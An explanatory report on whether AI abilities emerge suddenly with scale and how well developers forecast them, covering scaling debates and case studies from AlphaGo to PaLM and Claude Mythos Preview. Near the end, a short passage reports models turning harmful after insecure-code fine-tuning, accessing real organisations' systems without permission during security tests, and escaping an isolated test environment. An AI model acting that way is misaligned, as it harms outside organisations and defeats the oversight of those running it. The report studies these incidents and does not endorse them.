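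Developers could not keep improving models for long with small amounts of post-training compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that they could increase post-training compute ten-fold every four months. At that pace, a stage that began at 1% of pre-training compute would equal it after eight months, and tripling it again would double the compute of the whole run. Epoch AI therefore expected developers to return to larger runs, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra's estimated total is nearly 10^27 FLOP, almost five times GPT-4.5's.

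It is harder to tell whether very large pre-training runs have returned, because OpenAI has not disclosed how it divided Astra's compute between pre-training and post-training. If half went to post-training, pre-training used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than twice the estimate for GPT-4.5's total compute. Even with the lowest estimate of Astra's total, 5.2 × 10^26 FLOP, half would exceed GPT-4.5's total. So pre-training has probably grown again, unless post-training took well over half of the compute. You had told Transformer that he expected no new pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027, and the estimates for Astra are too rough to show whether OpenAI reached that size sooner.

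## Whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow

Scaling laws forecast a model's average loss, but particular abilities, such as adding two numbers or writing a program that runs, don't always improve as smoothly. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic argued that developers can predict a model's overall loss but not which specific things it will be able to do, a combination they called paradoxical.

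They compared predicting a model's abilities to forecasting the weather. Seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on a given day, because one data point can vary much more than a broad average. Similarly, any one task is a tiny part of what a model can write, so the model's score on it can change quickly while the overall loss falls smoothly.

| Test | Smaller models | Larger model |
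|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition, GPT-3 | Under 1% below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion | 80% at 175 billion |
| MMLU exam questions, Gopher | Under 30% below 6 billion parameters (guessing gives 25%) | 60% at 280 billion |
| Programming problems, a Google model | 6% at 68 billion parameters | 13% at 138 billion |

The addition result is the most striking, but GPT-3 had no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters. The larger model used about 14 times as much training compute (calculated), so the ability could have improved steadily between the two sizes and still appeared to jump.

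Ganguli and colleagues also described unpredictability that remains after training and increases as models grow. People can type anything into a language model, so an ability may stay unknown until someone asks for it. For example, the makers of the video game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found they could get it to discuss any topic with the right inputs.

### What counts as emergent

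A few months later, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) named the sudden cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. On a graph, the score stays near the level of random guessing up to some amount of training compute, then rises well above that level.

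"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" collected cases of sudden improvement from published results for models such as GPT-3, Gopher, and Google's LaMDA and PaLM. In most cases, the model saw a few worked examples in its prompt and then had to answer a new question. Two of the paper's co-authors also sorted all 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced set of tests, by hand. By a count of their lists, 67 tasks were emergent, meaning that scores stayed near random in smaller models and then rose sharply in larger ones. Scores rose smoothly on 58 tasks, and no model beat guessing on 45. The other 40 fitted none of these groups, in some cases because the results were too noisy. About a third of the tasks therefore showed a sudden rise, though the sorting involved judgement because "near random" has no exact boundary.

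The training compute at which an ability appears can differ about a hundredfold between tasks. GPT-3 began to do three-digit addition and subtraction at 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing at around 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and PaLM first succeeded at 2.5 × 10^24.

GPT-3's developers suggested that it failed at the Word in Context benchmark because of its architecture or training objective, and they proposed training a different kind of model of similar size. PaLM later succeeded with the same general design as GPT-3 and about eight times the compute, so GPT-3's failure had misled its developers.

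The thresholds aren't fixed, however. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models had not, although it used less training compute than either. Wei and colleagues suggested better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons. A threshold such as 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP therefore applies to one family of models, and a later family may need less.

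### The measurement objection

The best-known objection is that the suddenness comes from the way researchers score the tests. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, set out the argument in steps:

1. As models grow, their loss per token falls smoothly.
2. The probability of getting a token right, which is e^(−loss), therefore rises smoothly.
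3. Many tests give credit only when the whole answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets an answer of L tokens right with probability p^L.
4. For long answers, p^L stays close to zero while p improves, then climbs steeply as p approaches 1.
5. Tests have a limited number of questions, so a very low success rate often appears as zero. Researchers also have few large models to test, which leaves gaps in the curve.

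If these steps are right, the score can rise sharply without a sharp change in the model, for example when a 20-token answer is scored all or nothing.

| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Whole answers right (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.98 | 0.4 | 67% |

Progress looks steady if you count wrong tokens, but if you count correct answers, a model seems to have learned the task suddenly. On a 50-question test, the first model would score zero more than half the time.

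The third step is the weakest because tokens aren't independent. One early mistake can spoil the rest of an answer. Schaeffer and colleagues accept this but say that treating tokens as independent still gives curves that look like the published ones.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability could come from the way answers are scored. It used GPT-3 models, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. Accuracy seemed to jump when the answer had four or five digits, but the improvement was smooth when the same answers were scored by how many tokens would have to change to make them correct. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. Accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as p^L, the probability of getting all L tokens right if each is independently right with probability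 p.

Other models' answers weren't available, so the team examined their published scores. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed for BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring methods. One required an exact match with the right answer, and the other gave a point on a multiple-choice question only if the model put the highest probability on the correct option. This concentration is meaningful because BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways. LaMDA's jumps disappeared when the team rescored its multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer and so gives partial credit for being close.

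Finally, the researchers created jumps on purpose in vision models, where they knew of no reports of sudden abilities. In one experiment, small networks compressed and reconstructed photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear abruptly. In another, models classified handwritten characters, and a jump appeared when the score required every character in a sequence to be right. These experiments show that a scoring rule can produce a jump, but not that one caused any particular jump in a language model.

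The scoring rule explains less of a jump when answers are short, and GPT-3's results on three-digit addition suggest that it is only part of the explanation. If the answer has three digits and the model gets each one right independently, whole-answer scores of 8% and 80% work out to 43% and 93% per digit. That rise is less dramatic, but accuracy per digit still more than doubles between two neighbouring models.

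Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper says, more cautiously, that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages and that language models may still have real ones.

### Why the objection doesn't settle the matter

One reply is that people often need the whole answer to be correct. A bank transfer with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account, and a program with one wrong token may not run. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* about business and policy decisions, where the result that matters may be all or nothing. Schaeffer and colleagues agree that the best measure depends on what people want.

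If accuracy per token improves smoothly, developers could still extrapolate it to help forecast the score for whole answers. But a small error in the per-token forecast can become a much larger one in the whole-answer score. If a developer expected 0.95 per token and the model reached 0.98, the forecast for a 20-token answer would be 36% (0.95²⁰) and the actual score 67% (0.98²⁰).

Another reply is that some jumps survive smoother scoring. Before the objection appeared, Wei and colleagues had scored three BIG-Bench tasks with measures that give partial credit, and the sudden rises remained. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the measures included BLEU and ROUGE, which compare sequences of words. Schaeffer and colleagues found in simulations that both scores fall sharply when the error rate per token rises only slightly. Wei and colleagues' data also partly support the objection,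 because on all six tasks they checked, the loss on the correct answer was already improving while the usual score remained near chance.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 tasks. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whether they were large with less training or small with more. On eight tasks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and maths word problems in both languages, scores were no better than guessing until loss fell to about 2.2.

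For the two sets of exam questions, Du and colleagues also plotted the Brier score and the probability the model gave to the correct option. Both showed the same threshold. The Brier score improved somewhat before the threshold, but they argue that such an improvement doesn't always mean a model is getting better at the task. Snell and colleagues likewise found that a jump on MMLU remained when they scored the models by probability.

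So the measurement objection fails for at least some tasks. But scores in Du and colleagues' study rose gradually after the threshold, so the abilities started late rather than appearing all at once. The value of 2.2 depends on the text and tokens they used, so other developers can't treat it as a general rule.

A model's score on multiple-choice questions depends on the probability it gives to the wrong options as well as the right one, and *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies this as the reason such scores are hard to predict. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 20%, but raises that of a wrong answer from 9% to 25%. It now gets the question wrong. Wei and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in three multiple-choice tasks, where the loss at first improved for right and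 wrong options alike, and the score rose only when the two losses diverged.

*Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness of new abilities as contested in October 2026. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary, and interprets them as signs of a real reorganisation inside the model. But the models were small, and a change in vocabulary is very different from an ability such as solving maths problems.

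### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

Developers need to know whether they can forecast an ability before paying for a large training run. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an unusually clear attempt. Shortly after training began, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code with high accuracy, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

OpenAI also registered forecasts for HumanEval, a test in which models write short Python functions. Here it used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, which works out to about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, close to what the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 used. It fitted

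average of −log(pass rate) = α × compute^(−k),

where the pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed. To measure low pass rates, OpenAI let the small models try each problem many times. This is close to the remedy that Schaeffer and colleagues recommend, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts no longer looks the same as one that can't solve it.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the others into six groups by difficulty. Its forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. Its forecasts for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 scored below the forecast on the easiest problems.

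The method can't forecast an ability that the small models lack entirely, because it needs every small model to solve each problem at least once. It also predicts the average logarithm of the pass rates rather than the usual score, which is the average pass rate. If a model passes one problem every time and another 1% of the time, its average pass rate is 50.5%, but the average logarithm corresponds to a pass rate of 10%.

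OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict and gave the example of Hindsight Neglect, a task that asks whether a person was right to take a bet given the odds at the time, regardless of the outcome. Earlier models had done worse on it as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so a straight extrapolation would have wrongly predicted a further decline. OpenAI doesn't report having recorded a forecast for the task beforehand, so this is evidence that the trend was misleading, not that OpenAI made a failed prediction.

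### Forecasting an ability that models don't yet have

Snell and colleagues studied the harder case, in which every existing model still does no better than chance on a task. They found that fine-tuning, meaning further training on examples of the task, makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. With more examples, it appears in even weaker models.

To turn this into a forecast, the researchers took partly trained versions of a small open model and fine-tuned them on different amounts of data. For each amount, they found the loss at which scores began to rise. They then fitted a curve to these thresholds and extended it back to the handful of examples that would fit in a prompt, to estimate when a future model will manage the task without fine-tuning.

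The researchers tested the method on four benchmarks where larger models had already succeeded, so they could check the estimates. The estimated thresholds were within 0.1 of the true loss, and often much closer. In the best cases, the method worked with a quarter of the compute the ability eventually required. At the recent growth rate of 5× a year, that works out to about ten months' warning.

An error of 0.1 in loss corresponds to a factor of roughly 3.6 in compute, nearly as large as the four-fold lead that the method offers. This estimate uses the formula by Hoffmann and colleagues, in which a ten-fold rise in compute between 10^19 and 10^25 FLOP lowers the loss by about 0.18 on average. The comparison is only approximate because the two studies used different text.

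*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) uses results from about 100 public models instead of training new ones. It assumes that a few underlying abilities explain most scores, and that model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities. In this analysis, several supposedly emergent abilities follow smooth S-shaped curves that can be predicted from smaller models. Ruan also reports precisely predicting GPT-4's performance as an agent from simpler benchmarks. But this kind of prediction requires scores on those benchmarks, so it's more useful for anticipating how a model will do on a harder test than for deciding whether to train it.

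### More recent methods

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) explains that many forecasts now work in two stages. The forecaster first predicts a model's loss, either on general text or on the task itself, and then converts the loss into a test score. The second stage is less reliable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed existing data and found that, after a suitable transformation, scores closely followed a straight-line trend in only 39% of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

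Some researchers have responded by adding more information to the formula. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) predicts performance from both training compute and the amount of context in the prompt. Its formula, fitted to versions of the Llama 2 model, also worked for other models across a thousand-fold range of compute. The paper covers only arithmetic reasoning, common sense and translation.

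Performance on some tasks improves steadily with scale, while on others it levels off or gets worse. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, therefore replaced fixed formulas with a neural network trained to continue the curves of existing models' scores. Its predictions of accuracy on 66 tasks were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped formula. It also worked on types of model and tasks that were not in its training data.

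A forecast with an impressive average error of two points can still miss badly on a single task. If it were perfect on 65 tasks and wrong by 60 points on the last, its average error would be only 0.9 points (60 divided by 66). Someone choosing between two training plans could ignore that miss, but it would matter to someone worried about a single dangerous ability.

### How far ahead developers can see

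The distance that a forecast can cover depends heavily on what it predicts.

| What the forecast predicts | Compute of the models used | Lead time at 5× a year (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's loss, OpenAI | At most 1/10,000 of the final run | 5.7 years |
| GPT-4's coding on most HumanEval problems, OpenAI | At most 1/1,000 | 4.3 years |
| When a model stops guessing, Snell and colleagues | 1/4, in the best cases | 10 months |

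Developers can now predict a model's loss and its average score across many tasks well. They can also predict scores on individual tasks over small increases in scale, provided that smaller models already succeed some of the time and the training method stays the same. OpenAI's small models, for instance, used the same methods as GPT-4. A new method can make such a forecast wrong. For example, GPT-5, a reasoning model, beat GPT-4.5 with less training compute.

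Nobody can reliably predict when a model will gain an ability that all current models lack, although fine-tuning sometimes gives a little advance warning. Every method described here requires an existing test, so none can forecast an ability that nobody has thought to measure.

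## Cases in which developers reported surprise

Because the forecasts have gaps, new abilities should sometimes surprise developers. A result counts as a surprise here if, as far as the record shows, it differed from what the developer had expected. The amazement of users, journalists or rival experts is weaker evidence that the developer was surprised, because they usually know less than the developer about how the model was doing during training.

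People also use the word for several things that may not have surprised the developer at all.

| What happened | Why the developer may not have been surprised |
|---|---|
| A model gained an ability that nobody trained it for | The developer may have expected related training to produce it |
| Users found an ability after release | The developer may have known about it, or had no expectation either way |
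| Nobody can explain how a model does something | People often expect results they can't explain |
| A model gave an answer or made a move that nobody foresaw | The developer may have built it to find such answers |
| A model did something its developer didn't want | The developer may have known it was able to |
| Far more people wanted the product than expected | The product may have worked exactly as expected |

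An effect can be unexplained without being surprising. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about 70 years before researchers worked out how it relieves pain, but the relief didn't surprise them. Surprise at a product's popularity is also different from surprise at its abilities. ChatGPT's popularity could have surprised OpenAI in late 2022 even if its staff had already seen the model give every kind of answer it gave the public.

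A developer who gave an ability a 30% chance of appearing has less reason to be surprised by it than one who gave it a 1% chance. Developers seldom publish such estimates, so outsiders have to judge how surprised developers were from what they said and when.

### How good the evidence is

Evidence of surprise comes in four grades, from strongest to weakest:

1. **A forecast recorded before the result.** Anyone can compare the two, and the developer can't adjust the forecast afterwards.
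2. **A statement in the original paper, announcement or system card** (the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and risks). The people who did the work usually write it soon after the result, but they already know how things turned out.
3. **A later recollection.** Once people know an outcome, they tend to misremember how likely they had thought it was.
4. **A promotional remark**, for instance on a stage or in a television interview. The speaker may not have done the work and usually gains from making it sound remarkable.

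The well-known cases mostly rest on the lower three grades. Papers can also contain promotional remarks, so where a statement appears doesn't settle how far to trust it. A statement is more convincing when it includes the reason for the expectation, because readers can then check that reason.

### AlphaGo's move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a Go match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. In the second game, one commentator called AlphaGo's move 37 very strange, and another thought it was a mistake. Lee took nearly fifteen minutes to reply, according to *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* (2016), a journalist's account from Seoul. AlphaGo won the game and took the match 4–1.

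David Silver, who led AlphaGo's development, was watching from a control room. The journalist reports that Silver had no more insight into the move than anyone else when AlphaGo played it. After the game, Silver checked its calculations. Based on what it had learned from human games, AlphaGo had estimated a one in ten thousand chance that a person would play the move. A Go board has at least 325 empty points after 36 moves, so someone choosing among them at random would have been about 30 times as likely to play there (arithmetic). But AlphaGo had also learned from games against versions of itself, and on that basis it rated the move as likely to succeed.

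Google DeepMind describes AlphaGo's move as having "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used", without adding that the estimate was about human players. The figure was not the chance that AlphaGo would play the move, and it does not show what DeepMind's team expected. Google DeepMind gives the same odds for a move that Lee played in the fourth game.

The team had designed AlphaGo to go beyond human play. When DeepMind first presented its approach, before the match, Silver said the program had learned to discover new strategies for itself. One of AlphaGo's creators, quoted in Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, said "we have no idea what moves it will come up with". Anyone who writes a program that plays better than they do is in the same position, because if they could predict its every move, they could play as well as it does.

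Move 37 was therefore an unforeseen example of something the developers were trying to produce. Fan Hui, a three-time European champion, is the person close to the team whose surprise is best documented. He had advised DeepMind and played against AlphaGo for five months, and he still said he had never seen a human play such a move. But this remark compares AlphaGo with human players, and he may well have seen it make other strange moves.

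Later accounts add little about the developers' expectations. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Demis Hassabis (2026), DeepMind's chief executive, recalls that professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake. He also writes that AlphaGo beat a world champion a decade before many experts had thought possible. The timing would have surprised those experts, but DeepMind had arranged a public match against Lee, so it must have thought that AlphaGo had a reasonable chance.

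### GPT-2's French

OpenAI's researchers stated their surprise much more directly in 2019, when GPT-2 translated some French. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had trained on WebText, about 8 million web pages that OpenAI gathered by following links from Reddit. OpenAI had deliberately removed the pages that weren't in English.

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues tested GPT-2 on translation without training it for the task. They gave it several English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its French translation, then a new English sentence and an equals sign. They took the first sentence GPT-2 generated as its translation. They scored the results against a human translation with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100.

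GPT-2 scored 5 when translating from English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent. It scored 11.5 from French into English, which beat several systems built to learn translation without translated examples, although the best system of that type scored 33.5. The researchers attributed the difference to GPT-2's strong command of English.

They wrote that performance on this task "was surprising to us" because they had filtered out languages other than English. To check the filter, they ran a language detector over WebText and found about 10 megabytes of French, about 500 times less than earlier projects of this kind had used. That works out to only 0.025% of WebText's 40 gigabytes, but at six bytes a word it is still nearly 1.7 million words, or about 20 novels.

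Some of the French in WebText came with a translation. The paper prints examples in which an English speaker quotes a French sentence and then explains what it means, or remarks that "perfume" sounds better as "parfum". Learning to predict such passages gives a model some training in translation.

GPT-2's ability to translate was a real but limited surprise. Radford and colleagues had already speculated that a large enough model would learn tasks from examples that occur naturally in text. They say they were inspired in part by an earlier model that was trained to write Wikipedia articles and also learned to translate names between languages. They presumably thought translation was possible, since they tested for it, but they hadn't expected GPT-2 to translate so well after training on text from which they had tried to remove French.

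Later research helped explain the result. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, found significant amounts of other languages in common collections of "English" training text. The share can be under 1%, which is within the error rate of good language detectors, so a developer may wrongly believe that a model has seen only English. One percent of the 300 billion tokens that GPT-3 trained on would be 3 billion tokens. OpenAI's researchers were surprised because they had misjudged their data, or how little text in another language a model needs. A developer who knew about the French left in the data would have had a better chance of predicting the result.

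### DALL·E's image transformations

In January 2021, OpenAI announced DALL·E, a model that draws pictures from written captions. OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021) reports that the model could also transform one image into another when prompted in the right way. OpenAI wrote, "We did not anticipate that this capability would emerge," and had changed nothing in the network or its training to encourage it.

The ability depends on DALL·E producing a picture piece by piece. The model is a 12-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that treats a caption and a picture as one sequence, with up to 256 tokens for the caption and 1,024 for the picture. It predicts the picture's tokens, which form a 32 × 32 grid, one after another, so a user can supply the top of a picture and let the model complete the rest. If the user supplies a top half showing a cat and asks in the caption for the same cat as a sketch underneath,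 DALL·E has to keep the cat's shape and change the style to complete the picture correctly.

OpenAI had trained the model to match pictures to captions, and completing a partial picture was a by-product of that training. Following an instruction about how one part of a picture should relate to another goes further. The announcement compares this ability to that of GPT-3, which could already translate a sentence into French when the prompt asked it to. Someone who took GPT-3's example seriously in 2020 might have predicted that a similar model would follow instructions about pictures.

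But OpenAI says it did not expect this ability, and its next step fits that account. According to the announcement, the results led OpenAI to test DALL·E on Raven's progressive matrices, an old visual intelligence test in which people work out the missing part of a pattern. If the company had expected the ability, it would more likely have planned such a test from the start. This is the clearest statement among these cases that developers had not expected an ability, but it comes from an announcement meant to attract interest, and there is no earlier forecast to compare it with.

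The announcement is less informative about how well DALL·E performed the transformations. For each caption, OpenAI generated 512 pictures, ranked them with another model called CLIP, and displayed the top 32. If CLIP ranked the pictures perfectly, DALL·E could have filled the display by succeeding only once in every 16 attempts (32 of 512). OpenAI also warned that DALL·E often failed when someone reworded a caption or asked for several objects at once. OpenAI was surprised that DALL·E could do the transformations at all, which doesn't imply that it did them reliably.

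### Google's Bengali claim

The most widely heard claim of this kind is much weaker. It comes from interviews with Google executives that the American television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast on April 16, 2023. The correspondent, Scott Pelley, said that some AI systems were teaching themselves skills "that they weren't expected to have". His example was a Google program that had adapted on its own to prompts in the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know", according to the transcript in CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?* (2023).

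James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, then said that the program, after very little prompting in Bengali, "can now translate all of Bengali". Pichai added that people in the field call one aspect of these systems a black box, because they can't fully tell why a system gave a particular answer.

Neither executive said in the broadcast that the result had surprised Google. Manyika said that Google had "discovered" the ability, and Pichai was talking about how hard it is to explain a model's answers. Pelley said in his narration that the skill was unexpected and that Google hadn't trained the program in Bengali. The executives may not have heard this narration before the broadcast.

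The claim became stronger as others repeated it. Quartz wrote that the system had taught itself Bengali and that Pichai had confirmed that AI still surprises experts, but the remark it quoted from him was about not fully understanding the technology.

The program was PaLM, and two researchers soon pointed out that Google had trained it on Bengali. BuzzFeed News reported that Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, cited Google's own paper on the model, which says that Bengali made up 0.026% of the training data. She added that an AI can't produce well-formed sentences in a language it has never had access to.

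Bengali made up only 0.026% of PaLM's training data, but that was still about 200 million tokens. PaLM's largest version has 540 billion parameters and used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which implies about 770 billion training tokens under the formula for training compute. It's hard to say how many Bengali words PaLM trained on, because Bengali script usually needs more tokens per word than English. But even if each token stood for a single byte, PaLM would have trained on about 20 times as much Bengali as GPT-2 did French (arithmetic).

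After the broadcast, Google spokesperson Jason Post told BuzzFeed News that the company had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. He said Google had trained the model to complete sentences in many languages, but not to translate or answer questions. The distinction is fair, since reading a language and translating it are different skills. By Google's account, PaLM gained an ability it hadn't been trained for, but that doesn't mean the ability was unexpected.

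Google had good reasons to expect PaLM's ability in Bengali. GPT-2 had translated some French four years before the broadcast, and French made up almost exactly the same share of its training text as Bengali did of PaLM's. Google had also shown PaLM answering questions in Bengali at its 2022 developer conference, about a year before the broadcast presented the ability as a mystery.

At the conference, Pichai had also said that "PaLM has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English". This would make the translation more impressive, but it is hard to guarantee for a model trained on web text. OpenAI's WebText dataset still contained French sentences with English translations after the company had tried to remove the French. Researchers call the accidental presence of translations in training data incidental bilingualism, and *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023) studied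 its role in PaLM's ability to translate.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, also objected to Manyika's phrase "all of Bengali," asking what it meant and how anyone had tested it. Manyika gave no score in the broadcast, whereas OpenAI had published GPT-2's translation scores, including one lower than the score for replacing each word using a bilingual dictionary. Without a score or a record of what Google had expected, the Bengali story provides evidence that PaLM could translate but almost no evidence that Google was surprised.

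### Claude Mythos Preview's cyber skills

A similar distinction between training and expectation applies to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, who were to use it for defence. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They said the skills had come from general improvements in code, reasoning and working independently.

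The change from earlier models was large. In one test, Anthropic had its models try to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. In another, the models searched for ways to crash open-source programs, starting from about 7,000 places in the code. Anthropic graded each crash from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, full control over what the program does next.

| Test | Earlier model | Mythos Preview |
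|---|---|---|
| Working attacks on Firefox | 2, in several hundred attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 | 181 |
| Crashes at tiers 1 and 2 | About 250 to 275 each for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | 595 |
| Crashes at tier 5 | 0 | 10 |

The size of the leap depends on the measure. Mild crashes a little more than doubled, while full takeovers went from none to ten and the Firefox attacks rose about 90-fold (arithmetic). A working attack usually requires several steps in a row, so steady progress on each step can look like a sudden jump, as with long answers scored all or nothing. If an attack needed ten independent steps, raising each step's success rate from 60% to 93% would raise the overall rate from 0.6% to 48% (arithmetic).

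Anthropic had reasons to expect some of this. Carlini and colleagues write that the company regularly ran the crash test on its models, so it was already watching for these skills. The test included a top tier that Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 never reached. A month before the announcement, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was "currently" much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, which left open the possibility that a later model might do both. Carlini and colleagues also explain that the same improvements help a model repair software and attack it. A developer working to improve a model's programming could have made this connection beforehand.

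According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), there were also early signs during training that Mythos Preview would have very strong general capabilities. Anthropic was concerned enough to hold a 24-hour internal review, its first such review, before letting staff use an early version widely from February 24. The system card then describes a "striking leap" in cyber skills, which Anthropic found in its own testing. So the company expected a strong model before it knew how strong the model's cyber skills would be.

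The AI Security Institute, a British government body, has tracked AI's cyber skills since 2023. It found that Mythos Preview was a step up from earlier models at a time when these skills were already improving rapidly. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. From the outside, the result looked like a large advance that continued an existing trend.

"Striking" describes the size of a change and "not explicitly trained" describes its cause, but neither phrase shows what Anthropic had expected. The developers may well have been surprised by how far Mythos Preview had come in a month or two, but these statements show only that they hadn't specifically aimed for its cyber skills.

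Developers use the word "emerge" in several ways, which adds to the confusion. Carlini and colleagues use it for a side effect of general improvement. OpenAI used it for an ability it hadn't anticipated in DALL·E. Google's spokesperson used it for skills that PaLM hadn't been trained on directly, and AlphaGo's creator used it for individual moves. Only OpenAI's use clearly implies surprise, and none of these uses necessarily refers to an emergent ability in Wei and colleagues' sense.

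### Unexpected behaviour

A model can also surprise its developers by doing something they already knew it could do. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. The models could already write hostile sentences before the fine-tuning, but they did so more readily afterward.

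AI companies also disclosed unauthorized behaviour by their models in July 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models gained access to the real systems of three organisations without permission during security tests. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing the test transcripts. Nine days before Anthropic's disclosure, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

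Anthropic had already published evidence in April that a Claude model could break into software. The incidents showed models using such skills against organisations that were not meant to be part of a test. A forecast of how well a model can attack a computer would not have predicted this, because it would not cover how the model will use that ability.

### Why surprising results get more attention

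Developers gain from sounding surprised, because an ability that appeared by itself makes a better story than one a team spent a year working towards, and it suggests that the technology can still improve. Mitchell argued that belief in "magic" properties served Google's publicity goals. Google had a reason to want publicity at the time of the broadcast, since Microsoft had linked its search engine to a chatbot two months earlier and Google had just released its own chatbot.

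In his 2026 essay, Hassabis writes that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, had "its own Move 37 moment" when it found a new way to multiply matrices. The phrase likens this later success to the famous surprise in the Go match, but it doesn't indicate whether anyone at the company had expected the result.

Developers have reasons to hide surprise as well. When Pichai told *60 Minutes* that people in the field don't fully understand these systems, Pelley asked why Google had "turned it loose on society". A company that admits it didn't foresee an ability invites the same question about the next one, especially if the ability is dangerous. Bender argues that talk of mysterious properties makes it harder to write suitable regulation. Because companies have reasons both to exaggerate surprise and to hide it, it's hard to say whether they report more surprises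 than they experience or fewer.

The public is more likely to hear about surprising results than expected ones. A developer runs hundreds of tests on a new model, and most come out roughly as expected, but developers rarely publicize those. If a developer predicted a range of scores for each of the 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, getting 95% of the ranges right would be excellent forecasting. About ten results would still fall outside the ranges, and perhaps five of those would be better than expected. If the developer described only those five, it would seem to have little idea of what its model could do.

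Disappointing results are surprises too, but people rarely retell them. The GPT-2 paper openly reports several weak results, though its French translation makes a better anecdote. The model's summaries of news articles scored 21.4 on the measure used, barely above the 21.0 for three sentences picked at random from the same article. It answered only 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly.

The statements about GPT-2 and DALL·E show that developers are sometimes surprised, but no number of such anecdotes can show how often. To estimate that, developers would have to write down what they expected from every test before seeing the results, and researchers would have to count all the tests, including those with unremarkable results.

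## How forecasts made in advance turned out

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, wrote that he was surprised by a forecast that AI would score over 50% on a set of competition maths problems by 2025. AI reached that score in 2022. His remark is good evidence that progress was faster than he expected, because he made it before the result was known.

It also matters who made the forecast. A developer's staff know about its unreleased models. Outside AI experts know the field but usually learn of a new model when everyone else does. General forecasters, including "superforecasters" with strong records across many subjects, may know little about AI. In a comment on Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), one forecaster said he had skipped a contest question because he knew GPT-4's result many months before the public.

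### Maths and exam scores

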